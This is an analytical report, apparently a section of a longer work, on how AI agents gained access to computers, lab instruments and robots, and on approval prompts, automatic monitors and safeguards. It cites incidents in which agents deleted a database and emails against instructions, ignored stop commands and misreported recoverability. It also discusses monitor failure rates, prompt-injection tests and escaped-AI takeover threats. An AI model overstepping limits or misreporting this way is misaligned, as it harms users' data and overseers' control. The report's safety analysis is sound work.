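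Agents gained much broader access on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. Only developers could use it at first, and Anthropic advised them to run it on an isolated virtual machine with few privileges. OpenAI released its equivalent, Operator, on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator could fill in the kind of form that the 2023 browsing plugin couldn't submit, but it asked the user before placing an order or sending an email. In July 2025 OpenAI added the same ability to ChatGPT as "agent mode", which was also available to subscribers on the $20 plan.

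An agent that can operate a screen doesn't need a special connector, because it can use any service that has a web page. This makes it much harder to tell what the agent can do from a list of its permitted tools. As Stein points out, a tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, whereas a browser might download a file the user needs or malware. General-purpose tools of this kind rose from 41% to 50% of MCP downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and nearly all of them could make changes as well as read data.

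The other route was MCP itself, which Anthropic published on 25 November 2024 as an open format that anyone could use without joining a waiting list. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the developer of the connecting program decides whether to include that step. Stein's count of public tools grew 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. The format is now used to connect to laboratory instruments as well as software.

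Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025. By default, it asked for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this setting "purposefully conservative" and notes that it stops people from starting a large task and walking away. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model checks potentially risky actions in place of the user (SQ Magazine, 2026). Auto mode became the default for most subscribers on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI had loosened one restriction on its own coding agent, Codex, more quickly. The online version launched in May 2025 with no internet access while it worked, and in early June OpenAI let users turn the connection on.

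In 2026 agents like these reached many people who don't write software. In January Anthropic released Cowork, which works on the files on a user's computer, to subscribers on its most expensive individual plan, and soon afterwards to those on a cheaper one. OpenClaw, a free AI agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, became very popular later that month. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, change files and run commands. The user chooses its limits, including whether to isolate it from the rest of the computer.

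| Tool | Opened | First restriction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | A small group from a waiting list | 7 weeks |
| AutoGPT | 30 March 2023 | Approval of each step | Until the user turned it off |
| MCP | 25 November 2024 | None on who could use it | – |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Subscribers paying $200 a month | Nearly 6 months |
| Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | Approval of each change and command | Nearly 18 months as the default; users could turn it off |
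| Codex (online version) | 16 May 2025 | No internet while working | Less than 3 weeks, then the user's choice |
| Cowork | 12 January 2026 | Subscribers on the most expensive individual plan | 4 days |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Whatever the user set | The user's choice |

The waiting lists and price limits only delayed access, and no regulator had to approve any of these steps. Approval prompts lasted longer, at least as a default. Gwern's argument about the drawbacks of human delay implies that companies would eventually drop them. Anthropic did, but it replaced the person with an automatic check rather than simply removing the limit.

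### What users did with the choice

The fullest evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and could see the context of each one, but couldn't group the calls by job. It therefore also studied Claude Code sessions, which it could follow from start to finish, though nearly all were software work.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

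Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking each action in advance. This is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The auto-approve figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to leave the agent alone from the beginning.

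The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of this seems like ordinary management, and it is little evidence of whether users would catch a dangerous command in time. Users also have to be watching to interrupt. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

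The customers' own agents had less human supervision on difficult work. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Supervision drops because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, but the drop is still worrying because a complex task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Although only 0.8% of the sampled actions looked irreversible, that was about 8,000 actions.

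All of these figures come from one company's customers. When Anthropic's staff checked some of Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests or simulations, which would make real use safer than it looks, and some customers may review an agent's work in ways Anthropic can't see. However, Anthropic's privacy rules remove any group of actions that involves too few customers, so a rare, dangerous use of an agent would be left out.

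Anthropic thinks people give its agents less freedom than the models could handle. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, users have been restricting agents even where a setting would allow them more freedom, which is some evidence against the idea that agents get access by default.

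### Is approval a real limit?

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company connects this with *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them.

The 93% figure can't show on its own whether approval works. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 2 of them are harmful. Users who accept 93% will refuse 70. If they read carefully, those 70 could include both harmful requests, and approval would be a perfect safeguard. If they refuse at random, each harmful request has a 7% chance of refusal, and the average number they catch is

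2 × 0.07 = 0.14.

The acceptance rate is the same in both cases. What matters is how people respond to the harmful requests in particular.

Anthropic later commissioned an experiment on this. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. At that rate, users in the example above would catch an average of 0.27 of the 2 harmful requests, much closer to the random case than to the careful one. Testers also became less attentive as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same effect as a hypothesis for future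 research.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved and would have allowed only 6 that a person had stopped.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change it was about to make. But its figures from real use support the same conclusion. By August 2026 users were accepting 97% of permission prompts, yet when Claude showed them a plan for a whole piece of work, they rejected 39% of the plans. People evidently do push back when a question is worth reading, but yet another request to run an obscure command usually isn't.

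*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, helps to explain the high acceptance rate. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time, so their repeated approvals may have reflected tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust. This casts some doubt on an earlier study in which Anthropic described the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust. It is also a reason not to let an agent treat a user's past approvals as permission for similar actions in future.

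An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it does make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic warns that auto mode can't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, though the experiment suggests that careful human review is hard to get.

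Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automatic check is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Outside testers hired by Anthropic found that none of their 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, though Willison would like more independent confirmation. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This least-privilege rule has a large advantage over both human and automatic review because it works even when neither the person nor the checker notices anything wrong.

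### Constant prompts or a hidden reviewer

Researchers have proposed many other ways for agents to ask for permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 such systems and then tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposals shared three aims: asking little of the user, stating permissions precisely, and enforcing them with ordinary code or the user's decision instead of an AI's judgement. None of the 21 fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

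The commercial products tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to rely on an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, and in one case it created an email draft this way. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval to do so.

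Once a user had given Cowork access to a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access inside the app, short of uninstalling it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session kept it. This gap is serious because the case for limits depends on owners being able to take access back. Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, and companies change such details often, so the faults they found may already be fixed.

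Security specialists seem to agree that the problem is unsolved. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and research ranked better permission systems for agents third among AI security priorities. The report discloses that some of the people who wrote it work for companies that would benefit from this.

### Lost files and a lost inbox

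In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

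In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It started deleting them anyway and ignored messages telling it to stop, so Yue ran to the computer to shut it down. The inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. Yue called the episode a beginner's mistake, which suggests that people who don't study AI safety could make it too.

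In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for auto-approve.) They classified 158 as confirmed incidents and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. In one incident, a user turned off delete protection in the coding program Cursor so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 28 reports, the agent had lost an instruction when its record of the session became too long, as happened to Yue.

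In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, the harm was at least partly permanent. In the cases where they knew how the agent reacted, it usually carried on as if nothing had happened.

These numbers can't show how often agents destroy files. Millions of people use coding agents, and those who lose a drive are far more likely to post about it than those who lose nothing, though many others will never report it. The 80 reports that involved auto-approve are also hard to interpret. They make up 28% of the collection, and users start about 25% of Claude Code sessions with approval prompts off. If the two figures were comparable, auto-approve would be hardly more dangerous than answering prompts. The figures cover different products and periods, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the finding that people approve nearly everything anyway.

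The companies' default settings also gave agents broad access. Zhong and colleagues compared six leading coding agents and found that three could change any file in the user's project without asking. Cursor's agent could also change files outside the project. Most of the six had a sandbox, which limits the files an agent's commands can reach. Users had to turn it on in three products. In two others it was on by default, but if a command failed inside the sandbox, the program offered to rerun it outside.

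Zhong and colleagues suggest making agents' mistakes reversible, so that users rely less on approving each action beforehand. They built a file system that shows an agent what each command actually did and holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden, destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the file system and interrupted the user less.

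This looks like a better use of human attention, since a person reviews one set of results instead of a hundred commands, but it still depends on that person reading the results. It also works only for changes that a computer can hold back. Nobody can undo it once an agent has read a password, so the system asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Sending an email or moving a motor would also need a check beforehand.

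### How dangerous the tools were

From 2023 to 2026, companies and users mostly gave agents access to fairly ordinary tools. Stein rated tools by how serious the decisions are in the jobs they support, and found that most tools able to act supported medium-stakes jobs, such as computer administration. Even in high-stakes jobs, the tools usually did the less important parts. Medical tools, for example, could process images but couldn't authorise a prescription. Stein looked at public tools, and companies may have riskier private ones.

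Payment tools were the main exception. Stein found 47 public MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new servers handled cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is hard to reverse.

The claim that AI agents will be given access to tools by default is close to correct for everyday software. Companies quickly gave agents access to each kind of tool, and widely reported accidents led to better safeguards but didn't reverse the trend. The claim is also meant to cover tools that could kill strangers, but four years of file editing and calendar updates are weak evidence for that, because someone who lets an agent edit files on their own laptop gets all of the convenience and usually bears most of the damage. AI companies have also been stricter about who may use their best hacking models.

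The findings on approval probably also apply to physical equipment. A person who has to approve a hundred routine requests a day will soon stop reading them, whether they concern files or valves. Owners of dangerous equipment would do better to require human approval only for a few important decisions and use hardware or fixed rules for the rest.

Screen control connects office software to dangerous equipment more directly. An agent that can operate an engineer's computer can use any program open on it, and at some plants that could include the software that controls pumps and other machinery. The plant's managers might give an AI access to that machinery without ever deciding to, just by letting an engineer install an assistant.

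## Laboratories: AI systems that run experiments

Scientists have usually connected AI to their instruments on purpose, because they want to run more experiments than they have time for. The first well-known case was Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). They let GPT-4 search the web, read technical manuals, run code and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of liquid between small containers.

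The chemists asked for two textbook reactions that join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, picked from the available reagents, worked out the volumes and wrote the robot's program. It got one command for a heating device wrong, then consulted the manual and corrected the code. Chemical analysis later found both products. People carried the plates between machines but made no decisions along the way.

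The experiment showed that GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot model, could run a robot that nobody had trained it to use. It is little evidence that GPT-4 could discover anything, because both reactions were thoroughly documented online. In a separate safety test, the system helped with some requests for dangerous substances and refused others.

### Six rounds at Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks later tried a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. Ginkgo runs a *cloud laboratory*, where robots carry out experiments that customers send over the internet. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six months in which GPT-5 designed experiments for the laboratory.

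GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery taken from broken-open cells instead of inside living ones. The mixture needs DNA, cell extract and many other ingredients, and a small change to one can alter the effect of another. The test product was a green fluorescent protein, whose glow makes it easy to measure.

For each batch, GPT-5 wrote files describing plastic plates with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 different mixtures, each repeated in four wells, plus controls. A checking program rejected any design that broke the rules on layout, controls, volumes or permitted ingredients. Ginkgo's software turned accepted designs into commands for dispensers, incubators and robotic arms, and sent the measurements back. GPT-5 analysed them, recorded its findings in notebook entries, and designed the next batch.

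The mixtures were not the only thing that changed between rounds, because people kept improving the set-up.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
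| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Switched to a new DNA template and a better cell extract; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced a new scoring method |

The rows add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures. Smith and colleagues give the same number of plates but 29,527 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. The main result doesn't depend on which count is right.

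GPT-5's cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more per litre. But these results come from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe produced less than a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure from the earlier team's paper, so differences between the two laboratories might explain part of the improvement.

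It is also hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the model got internet access and the record-holders' recipe, and the staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI acknowledges that people had to improve the procedures and handle the reagents, and that the result covers only one protein and one version of the method.

The limits on GPT-5 were tight, though mostly for practical reasons. People chose the protein and supplied the DNA, and the checking program accepted only listed ingredients, as a least-privilege rule would. The program was meant to catch designs that the robots couldn't carry out. Such a program would pass a harmful experiment if the ingredients and volumes were on its list.

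GPT-5 could propose new ingredients but couldn't buy them. It proposed more than 20, and Smith and colleagues bought those they could find for sale. They left out most of the enzymes it proposed because no company sold them. The model's experiments were therefore limited to ingredients that people could supply, even though nobody was trying to restrain it.

### Google's furnace

In materials science, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connected Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini models, to a partly automated furnace (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). The furnace uses chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a thin film on a surface. Small errors in temperature, timing or gas flow can ruin the film.

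Gemini adapted published types of growth recipes to this laboratory's equipment within minutes. The furnace then grew single layers of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide), each on the first attempt.

Three successes in three attempts is impressive, but it says little about reliability. If each attempt had only a 37% chance of working, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty, since

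0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05.

A laboratory would need many more runs than that before it could leave the furnace unattended. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that people still loaded the samples by hand and that nobody yet knows whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

Co-Scientist needed much more help with a harder material, an MXene. MXenes are layered compounds that chemists usually make by etching a solid with hazardous chemicals, and the aim was to find a safer way to make one in the furnace. According to TechFeed, Co-Scientist needed 25 rounds of human feedback to get a layered material resembling the target. Schmidgall and colleagues say further experiments must confirm its atomic structure.

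The contrast fits a broader pattern in which agents seem to do best where people have already written down most of the answer. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), a review centred on a related method of growing thin films, finds that agents struggle to work out new processes and that their results vary from run to run. This pattern is reassuring if the worry is that an AI will invent a dangerous material by itself, but less reassuring if the dangerous procedure is already in print.

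### Checks before each movement

*Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, which Google Research published on 16 October 2026, describes the company's next system, in which agents design biological molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to improve later designs. Google reports finding proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets.

A robot that handles liquids can crash a needle into a plate, suck up air from an empty well, or use the wrong container. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang 张, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, explains how Google's control system, VERID, guards against such errors. VERID maintains a "digital twin", a continuously updated model of the workbench that records the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well, the reagents and the supply of pipette tips. It checks each instruction for problems such as collisions and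 empty wells before sending it to the robot. It also saves video and a log of every action.

If the agents change the plan after seeing a result, VERID has to check the equipment and samples again. Those checks depend on how accurately the digital twin represents the lab. If a person moved a plate without updating the twin, the system could approve an unsafe movement.

The agents' scientific judgement needed checking too. In one search for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, the system appeared to have found better candidates, but when it added control experiments, they showed that the candidates didn't recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

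Interpreting the results was also a problem at A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley. In 2023 its developers reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but a group of outside chemists concluded that none was new. The robots had mixed and baked the powders as planned, but the chemists disputed how the developers had interpreted the products. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes students fixing A-Lab's problems remotely while the robots run.

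Google calls its October system a research prototype. According to Zhang, researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the experimental plan and supervise the robots. The sequence review matters most for safety, because VERID can establish that a transfer won't spill but can't determine whether anyone should make the molecule.

### A common language for instruments

Connecting a laboratory instrument to an AI system used to take specialists weeks or months, which slowed the spread of AI into laboratories regardless of what their owners wanted. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic released as a research preview on 27 August 2026, is intended to cut that time to hours or minutes. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia.

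The standard gives each device a driver, a small program that translates between the computer and the hardware. The driver accepts simple commands, such as "read" the temperature or "write" a new one, and lets agents on the network discover the device. It works with any device that software can already control, and with models from any company. An agent can then run several instruments together, and the early users show how varied these can be:

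- At Carnegie Mellon, an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras through three incompatible computers, and finished a set of drug-dose experiments about three times faster than before.
- The quantum computing company QuEra let an agent control parts of a laser system. The agent developed a controller that restores the laser's exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.
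- A student at the University of Washington used an agent to watch a machine that copies DNA and stop it at the right moment.

Anthropic's models were operating equipment, including the Berkeley beamline, before the standard that Forlini (2026), in Fortune, called the company's first move into physical AI. Anthropic also notes that many developers use Claude Code with individual machines. The standard mainly makes an existing practice quicker and easier to copy.

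Its main safety provision is a reference file for each device, which lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and what safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples. Users can add facts that software can't discover, such as the arm's weight, or let an agent interview them about the equipment. A consistent file is better than a warning in a paper manual the agent has never read, but it could include a user's mistakes. The file also describes the machine rather than the experiment, so it would list the same speed limit for moving a sealed tube whether the tube contained water or a virus.

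For fast or long jobs, the agent can write a script that sends the commands, so it doesn't have to think about each movement. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the effect through a camera, and wrote a program that aligned the beam with a single command. As with the nanoprobe scans, one approval would then cover the whole sequence.

Anthropic says Claude's grasp of the physical world still requires expert oversight. At the drug company Genentech, Claude treated errors caused by foam in protein samples as software bugs, and researchers had to guide it to the real cause. Anthropic plans to develop more safety tests with its partners and publish findings from the preview.

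Laboratories and manufacturers must apply to join the preview, so Anthropic can choose who gets the standard and learn from a limited number of users. This controlled deployment is temporary because Anthropic intends to make the standard open source, after which it won't be able to take it back. Instrument makers such as Tecan and Universal Robots are already adding support or planning to. A laboratory that buys their equipment may soon be able to connect an agent without a special project or a request to Anthropic.

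### Days without a scientist

AI agents can already run experiments for longer than people would want to watch them. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent brief instructions and let it measure tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. In campaigns lasting up to six days, the agent planned the measurements, ran the instruments, analysed the data and wrote a report.

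Qumus, a system from Princeton University, needs even less human help. It uses a robotic mini-laboratory to make devices from sheets of material a few atoms thick. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Qumus*, it can go from a scientific goal in ordinary language to a finished device, and people provide only the raw materials and electricity. Its sealed workstation handles one class of material, so it is much easier to automate than a general laboratory, but Qumus suggests that much of the loading and carrying people do at Ginkgo and Google will eventually be automated.

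Government laboratories are also connecting AI agents to robots. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), from the US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes AutoLabs, an agent that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot. The laboratory already had the robots, but setting up each experiment was slow. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that a shared facility at Carnegie Mellon now has more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space.

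Some scientists keep a closer record of the work they hand over to AI. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers. The agent must use a fixed recipe format, and a separate safety system applies its own rules. Before running any of the agent's recipes, the researchers decided to accept a mirror only if the spacing of its layers was within 3% of the human version. They also listed the decisions made during the experiments on the machine and noted whether a person or the agent had made each one. Such a list would help an inspector or an insurer, since "autonomous" can describe systems as different as Coscientist and Qumus.

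### Who is the customer?

Most of the systems so far belong to scientists who work beside them. Laboratories for hire, such as Ginkgo and Emerald Cloud Lab in California, take work from customers who may be on another continent and never meet the staff. These companies are an obvious choice for someone who wants to run a dangerous experiment but has no laboratory, so they need to know who is sending the work and what it is for.

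A laboratory that accepts orders from AI agents has to review experiments as well as customers. Ginkgo knew that its partner was OpenAI, but GPT-5 designed hundreds of plates after the partnership began. If a laboratory approves a customer once and then accepts whatever the customer's agent sends, a misguided agent or someone with a stolen account has the same access as the trusted scientist. Software could approve routine work with listed ingredients and send anything involving a new organism, gene or toxin to a biologist.

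The law mostly regulates work inside the laboratory. In the United States, a laboratory for hire needs the same registration as any other to hold the listed pathogens, whether a person or an AI sends the order. In Britain and the EU, a laboratory that genetically modifies microbes must assess the risks and notify the authorities. These rules stop a company from secretly doing the most dangerous work for a stranger. They don't specify how a company should verify a remote customer or handle a design no person has read, so those checks depend on company policy.

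A cloud laboratory has a strong reason to check its customers carefully, because its own staff and licence are at risk, but it also has a commercial reason to keep the checks quick, since customers pay for speed. Banks face the same conflict when they open accounts, and governments dealt with it by requiring banks to verify their customers. A similar duty would suit cloud laboratories well, because there are few of them and each already keeps detailed electronic records.

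### Screening DNA orders

Many biological experiments start with DNA that a company has made to order. Companies that screen their orders use software to compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and their staff check that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA. If the software finds a worrying match, a biologist reviews the order before the company ships it.

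Many of the largest suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. Members are usually estimated to have about 80% of the world's capacity. The agreement is voluntary, and other suppliers don't have to screen unless the law requires it.

The US government has tried to make screening of synthetic DNA orders standard by attaching conditions to research funding. A White House framework issued in 2024 told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan that July called for enforceable screening requirements for federally funded institutions and for suppliers to share information about suspicious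 customers. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the suppliers themselves to screen, which would also cover sales to private buyers who take no federal money.

Britain issued guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen sequences and customers, and asks buyers to choose suppliers that do, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require checks on certain synthetic DNA throughout the EU. The Act will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

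Screening catches many dangerous orders, but tests since 2023 have found that suppliers and their software sometimes let such orders through, including designs made with AI. The weaknesses are partly fixable. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in Science in 2025 that updated software caught about 97% of the AI designs most likely to work. That figure is an average over one set of test cases, and a future model might produce designs unlike any of them.

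False alarms are another difficulty, because harmful orders are so rare. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are harmful, and its software flags 9 of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. The staff would have

9 + (0.02 × 99,990) ≈ 2,009

orders to examine, and about one in 223 would be harmful. These figures are invented, but any very rare danger creates the same problem. The reviewers are specialists and a mistake could ruin the company, so they have more reason to concentrate than the testers who approved coding commands. Still, better software is useful for sparing them false alarms as well as for catching more threats.

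Screening DNA orders also protects people only if someone places an order. Ginkgo's staff supplied the DNA that GPT-5 used, but a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine could let an agent make new sequences on site. Screening would then depend on the laboratory or on locks built into the machine.

### Labour and supplies

"Access by default" describes fairly well how AI has spread through these laboratories. Scientists connected the models because it saved time, nobody needed a special licence to do it, and instrument makers are now competing to make it easier. Scientists weren't responding to an accident or scandal, and none has yet made them stop. The access has also been modest. GPT-5 mixed ingredients for a harmless protein, and Google's furnace grew films for electronics.

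Every one of these systems depends on people for something, which those who expect limits to hold can cite in their favour. Human labour limits how fast an AI can work, and workers can stop the work by walking away, but their involvement does much less to reveal what the work is for. A technician who loads a plate at Ginkgo can't see which of its 78 mixtures is unusual, and would have no reason to refuse if the paperwork was in order. The technician's position is close to that of Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. As laboratories automate the loading, technicians will also be less able to stop the work by walking away.

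People have a better opportunity to refuse an AI's request when it needs supplies, because a supplier outside the laboratory sees which item is being ordered and can apply a rule to it. An AI can't run an experiment that needs an enzyme the laboratory doesn't have. This protection is strongest for items that few companies sell, such as long pieces of synthetic DNA or samples of a listed pathogen, and it hardly exists for common chemicals and glassware.

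It also weakens as a laboratory builds up its own stock. Ginkgo's staff decided what to add to GPT-5's list one round at a time, which gave them several chances to reconsider. An agent with a full freezer and its own DNA-making machine could work for months before any outsider had a reason to look at its work.

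## Robots, vehicles and industrial plant

Laboratory furnaces, taxis, robots and industrial plants can all kill people, but the rules for putting an AI in control of them differ. Scientists can usually connect an AI to a laboratory furnace without outside approval. A company needs a permit to have an AI drive taxis in California, and the state can revoke it. Companies need no such permit to sell a general-purpose robot. Chemical plants and waterworks are an intermediate case, because safety regulators regulate the hazard but leave the choice of control software largely to the owner. If limits hold because an outside authority enforces them, they should be firmest for vehicles and weakest for robots.

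### What the new robots can do

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million of them at work at the end of 2024, many behind safety fences. Newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produce movements. Google, Nvidia and start-ups such as Figure and Physical Intelligence have built such models for robot arms, wheeled robots and humanoids.

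In 2025 Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 did household chores in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, stress that its developers needed recordings from many different robots and steps labelled by people, as well as a model trained on the web. Alt and colleagues add that models trained on large robot datasets still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks in tests of general skill. This is some evidence against the forecast that an AI able to do office work would soon learn to operate any robot, though the field is changing quickly.

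Capable robots are still scarce. The research firm Omdia estimated in January 2026 that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, and many went to researchers, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. Shipment figures are also a poor measure of how many robots do useful work every day. The total is in the millions if drones, driverless cars and household machines count as robots, but most of those can do only one kind of job.

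Humanoid robots have poor security. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that could give an attacker full control of several models made by Unitree, one of the largest humanoid manufacturers.

Existing safety standards don't help much, because they mainly prevent collisions that would injure someone. According to Alt and colleagues, most tasks in which a robot has to touch things therefore need a fence or similar equipment, which defeats the purpose of a robot that helps people in a kitchen. The standards also don't cover harm that happens later, such as a toddler being cut by a knife that a robot gently handed over.

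### RAND's case for weaker robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. The attacker might be a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI that has escaped human control. A flaw shared by many robots would let the attacker use them all at once. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, might make this easier to organise.

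Their main remedy is to build robots that can do less. They borrow a rule from computer security called least functionality, which is closely related to least privilege. Under this rule, a robot has only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires. A hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and a robot without a powerful onboard computer is less useful to an attacker who wants to run an advanced AI on it.

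This is Drexler's proposal for narrow services in physical form. It has one advantage over the software version because a software update that removes a rule from a robot's program can't add an arm or make a weak motor strong enough to break a bone.

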